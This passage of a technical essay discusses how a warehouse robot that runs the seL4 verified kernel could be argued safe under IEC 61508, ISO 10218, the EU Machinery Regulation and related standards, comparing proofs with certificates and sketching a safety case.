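A dangerous failure means the function wouldn't work if someone needed it, not that someone gets hurt. In a fleet that runs two million hours a year, a function that only just reaches level d could fail this way about twice a year.

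These rates apply to hardware, which breaks at random. Software doesn't wear out, and the same sequence of events triggers the same bug every time, so IEC 61508 sets no failure rate for bugs. It instead prescribes methods of development and checking, which get stricter as the level rises. A proof about the kernel is evidence against bugs but does not change the hardware's failure rate.

### Robot standards and the Machinery Regulation

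ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work alongside people, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It also limits the force and pressure that contact can put on each part of a person's body. A builder who sets v_set to 0.25 metres per second therefore has to measure the force and pressure of a collision at that speed. The robot's wheeled base would come under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks.

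The usual safe response in these standards is to stop the machine and cut power to its motors, which makes a two-legged robot fall over. ISO started work in 2025 on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

Unlike most standards, the EU's new Machinery Regulation is legally binding. It applies from 20 January 2027 (EU-OSHA, 2025) and replaces a 2006 directive. Under the regulation, control systems will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A verified kernel's isolation is useful evidence that they can.

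The regulation also requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. The European Parliament's summary lists two that involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or it could include the much more common networks that developers train once and then freeze.

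The answer matters for the warehouse robot because its person detector is a trained network and part of a safety function. The robot drives fast only when the detector reports that nobody is near. The learned policy probably isn't part of a safety function, as long as the speed monitor limits the policy's commands. A builder can avoid the question by keeping learned software out of every safety function, for example by never letting the robot exceed v_set or by using a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object without recognising it.

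### Freedom from interference

If critical and less critical programs share a computer, the safety standards by default require the builder to develop all of them to the level of the most critical one. For the warehouse robot, the builder would have to develop Linux and a large neural network to the same level as the speed monitor, which nobody can do. The exception applies when there is freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in one program can't cause another to violate a safety requirement. *Separation Kernel as a basis for certifiable applications and systems*, a 2019 article from the kernel vendor SYSGO, gives the example of a car's audio system and brakes, and describes the goal as separating them as if they ran on different processors.

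ISO 26262, the version of IEC 61508 for cars, divides interference into three kinds.

| Kind of interference | Example in the warehouse robot | What seL4 contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Linux overwrites the monitor's speed limit | The integrity theorem rules this out, in configurations that have it |
| Timing | The network driver keeps the monitor from running | Budgets limit the driver, with a correctness proof only on 64-bit RISC-V. Cores can still slow each other down through shared memory |
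| Communication | The detector's report arrives late, or is wrong | Only permitted programs can send reports. The monitor has to check their age and content itself |

Freedom from interference is the requirement in the safety standards that most closely matches seL4's theorems. If the builder can show it, the strict development methods apply only to the monitor, the motor driver and the few other programs that the safety functions need, and Linux can stay as it is.

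Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, has written a manual for builders who want to make this argument. Ihor Kuz describes the manual in a 2026 seL4 Foundation abstract. The builder first develops the program that runs the machine, then the safety function, such as stopping the machine if a person is too near. The builder then protects the safety function from memory corruption, faulty inputs and outputs, and similar hazards. Kry10 relies on seL4's isolation for much of that protection and adds services that supervise programs and restart them. A restart is safe only if the machine is in a safe state during the restart. If the warehouse robot's monitor takes half a second to restart while the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, the robot travels a metre unsupervised, unless the motor driver stops the wheels when commands cease.

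ABB, which makes protection and control systems for power grids and railways, has evaluated seL4 for a similar purpose. Philipp Scholl of ABB wants to run certified control functions with hard deadlines on the same hardware as less critical services. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide prompt security updates over a product's long life, but any change to certified software can require another assessment. Scholl therefore proposes a way to update the non-critical services without violating the assumptions behind the certified functions.

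The difficulties Scholl names come mostly from ABB's own products. Several teams wrote the software over decades for different operating systems, and it must still meet its timing deadlines after the move to seL4. The abstract mentions further limitations without specifying them and gives no timing results. It is evidence that a large manufacturer takes seL4 seriously, but it doesn't show that seL4 met ABB's requirements.

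### QNX has certificates and seL4 has proofs

QNX, BlackBerry's commercial microkernel, is in more than 275 million cars, according to Nils Brand of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE. AutoTechInsight's *Momenta and Xheart select QNX OS for Safety for autonomous driving platform* reports that the safety version of QNX is certified to ASIL D, the highest of the four levels in ISO 26262. QNX has no published proof like seL4's.

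| | QNX | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the code matches its specification | None published | Yes, for some configurations |
| Functional-safety certificate | ISO 26262, ASIL D | None known |
| Use in cars | More than 275 million | Some NIO models since 2024 |
| Who assembles the evidence for an assessor | Mostly the vendor | Mostly the builder |

If each of those cars runs for 300 hours a year, QNX gets more than 80 billion hours of use annually. A bug that often crashed cars in ordinary driving would almost certainly have been found. But QNX also runs dashboards and entertainment systems, so many of these hours are weak evidence about the safety version, and ordinary driving doesn't include the inputs that an attacker would choose. The seL4 proofs cover those inputs, but they don't cover faults in the processor or in an unverified configuration, which long service might reveal.

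As of December 2026, no seL4-based product appears to hold a functional-safety certificate. The nearest cases are these:

- NIO's seL4-based system handled body control in its first cars, according to Qu (2024), in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*. NIO lists this separately from chassis and motion control. Qu listed safety certification as a task for the future.
- Kry10's manual is a step towards certifying products and doesn't certify anything itself.
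- MEP, which makes voice systems for air traffic control, built SureVoice Solid on seL4. MEP's *SureVoice Solid* (2025) names the air-traffic software standards ED-153 and ED-109A and describes a safety case. The EU's aviation safety agency has also approved MEP, as Airport Suppliers' *MEP is the first company to receive the EASA ATM/ANS DPO approval* reports, but that approval is for the company as an organisation, not for seL4.

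Other systems have been certified. Xiaomi's Vela kernel received a certificate for ASIL D in 2026, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). Red Hat has one for ASIL B, two levels lower, for an in-vehicle system based on Linux. That system has a certificate that no seL4-based product has, even though nobody has proved Linux correct, because certification and proof establish different things.

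Houtermans, a safety consultant, advises builders in *Choosing an OS for Functional Safety* (2025) to decide early whether to buy a certified operating system or qualify one themselves, because some teams lose months by deciding too late. Builders who choose seL4 today will, in practice, have to qualify it themselves.

### Why a proof isn't enough for a certificate

Assessors examine how a company develops software as well as the software itself. When the certification company exida assessed another microkernel, Elektrobit's EB tresos Safety OS, it also audited the development process, according to Electronic Specifier's *Elektrobit achieves ASIL D and SIL 3 certification*. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives at its highest level. Many concern requirements, for example that each one can be traced back to what the aircraft needs, which a proof about the kernel doesn't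 show.

The standards also give proof a fairly small role. At its highest level, ISO 26262 "highly recommends" code inspection but only "recommends" formal verification. It defines the term so loosely that testing against a formal specification counts, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* explains. Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying computer security, requires formal proof at its top level, but only down to the design. seL4's proofs extend to the code, but the top level also requires other evidence, such as tests and a vulnerability analysis. L4Re, a related microkernel without comparable proofs, holds a Common Criteria certificate at a lower level from Germany's security agency, BSI (2025).

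Proof tools are another obstacle, because an assessor who accepts a proof instead of tests has to trust the program that checked it. The Foundation knows of no case in which anyone has qualified Isabelle/HOL for aircraft software. It argues that this should be feasible because Isabelle doesn't generate any of the kernel's code and so can't insert an error there, and aircraft rules are less strict for such tools. Isabelle's small core also checks every step of a proof. The argument is good, but nobody has yet tested it on an assessor. On 64-bit Arm, where the binary has no proof, the builder also has to justify the compiler by conventional methods.

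The assessors' case is strongest on hardware, because the standards require an estimate of how often the processor will fail and the proofs assume that it works. SYSGO's *Safety Certification Kits* puts the limit for pure software at SIL 3 and reserves SIL 4 for systems that include hardware.

In a 2020 article, Heiser argued that traditional safety engineering assumes faults are random, rare and independent, and that software violates all three assumptions. An attacker can trigger a known bug at will, a large program has hundreds of bugs, and one bug can help an attacker reach the next. At a car-testing facility proud of its safety record, he asked how much of the testing concerned cybersecurity and was told "nothing". The criticism is partly unfair to IEC 61508, which already treats bugs as systematic rather than random. But he is right about attackers, and the new rules in ISO 10218 and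 the Machinery Regulation suggest that standards writers now agree.

The 2026 seL4 Summit held a panel on why certification schemes still don't require formal verification. Its outline describes a deadlock in which authorities won't require a technology whose tools, training and pool of specialists are immature, and companies won't invest in those without a requirement that creates a market. The panel's moderator, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, puts more of the blame on his own field, calling the remaining obstacles "largely self-inflicted" and mentioning over-promising and tools that are painful to use.

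### A cybersecurity standard that accepts proofs

June Andronick has tried to break this deadlock in one European standard, EN 304 626. It covers the cybersecurity of operating systems under the Cyber Resilience Act, so complying with it wouldn't show that a robot is safe around people. Earlier drafts didn't mention formal verification, so the maker of a proved kernel would still have had to run an ordinary code analyser to look for memory errors that the proof had already excluded. Andronick submitted three additions, for proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and the drafting group accepted them all.

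The April 2026 draft of ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* has 16 profiles for different products, such as routers, phones and remote door locks. In 14 of them, a manufacturer may use a correctness proof instead of static code analysis. But 11 of those 14 also require run-time tests, boundary tests or a memory-safe language, even for proved code. No profile requires a proof of integrity or confidentiality. The correctness proof must also cover every security-relevant part of the product, which for a complete operating system means more than the kernel.

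The draft rightly requires a manufacturer who relies on a correctness proof to list the proof's assumptions in enough detail for others to know what to check on the real product. A safety standard for robots could usefully include the same rule.

The standard isn't in force yet. *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) reports that the public comment periods had closed by 11 November 2026, but a formal vote was still to come and the wording could change. Until the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, following it doesn't give a manufacturer the legal presumption that its product complies.

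### A safety case for the warehouse robot

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the faster version of the warehouse robot, the top claim could be:

*In this warehouse, whenever any part of the robot touches a person, that part is moving at no more than v_set, and the functions that ensure this fail dangerously less than once in a million hours.*

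The table divides it into smaller claims. Bold type marks the two to which the kernel proof contributes.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Part of the kernel proof |
|---|---|---|
| Contact at v_set doesn't cause serious injury | Measurements of force and pressure, accident records | None |
| The stopping-distance rule keeps contact at or below v_set | Proof about the robot's motion, braking tests on the real floor | None |
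| The monitor and motor driver follow the rule | Proofs of their code, tests | None, but it lets engineers verify each program separately |
| **No other program can alter the monitor or command the motors** | Integrity theorem, a check of the capability table, a working IOMMU or no DMA devices | Settles it, if the proof assumptions hold |
| **The monitor always runs on time** | Processor budgets, worst-case execution times, measurements under heavy load | Shows that the kernel enforces the budgets, on 64-bit RISC-V |
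| The robot detects every person early enough | Tests with people and dummies in many positions | None |
| Sensors, brakes and processor fail rarely enough | Failure rates, self-tests, maintenance records | None |
| Staff use and maintain the robot as intended | Training, site inspections | None |

The top claim is only as strong as the weakest of these. If the robot meets ten people an hour and the builder wants fewer than one missed detection in a million hours, the detector must miss fewer than one person in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million encounters without a miss. No realistic test programme for a new learned detector comes close to that, so a builder would do better to use a laser scanner for this claim and let the detector lower the speed limit but not raise it.

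### Separate safety controllers

Many industrial robots have a separate safety controller, so most of these questions about software don't arise. The controller is a small computer that reads the emergency stops, laser scanners and wheel speeds, and it can cut power to the motors whatever the main computer does. It usually has two processors that run the same checks and compare results, and it stops the robot if the results differ.

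The reason for two processors is easy to calculate. Let λ be the rate at which one processor fails dangerously, β the share of failures that hit both at once (from a power surge, for example), and T the time between inspections that would find a single failed processor. The pair then fails dangerously at a rate of roughly

βλ + λ²T.

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, β = 5% and T = 1,000 hours, this comes to about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a nineteenth of the rate for one processor. That moves the rate from level c to level d on the scale above. Self-tests that caught 90% of a single processor's dangerous faults in time would lower its rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is also within level d, but the standards also set requirements for the design.

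Moving the safety functions onto the main computer under seL4 would eliminate the separate safety controller and its wiring and save some money, which matters most on small robots. The safety monitor could also read from the motion controller where the arm is about to move and what the gripper is holding, data that a typical safety controller doesn't have.

In exchange, the builder would lose the second processor, and the safety functions would share a power supply, a clock and memory chips with everything else. The safety argument would also depend on the proof's assumptions about DMA, caches and single-core operation, which a computer with a graphics processor is likely to violate. An assessor would have to consider whether each new version of the main software affects the safety functions. ABB's update mechanism is meant to reduce this work.

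For a robot that can injure people, keeping the separate controller is the better choice for now. seL4 could run on that controller, whose simple hardware would suit its proofs. seL4 is also useful on the main computer, where it can, for example, keep a hijacked network driver from opening the gripper and dropping a crate on someone. A controller that checks only speed and distance wouldn't prevent that.
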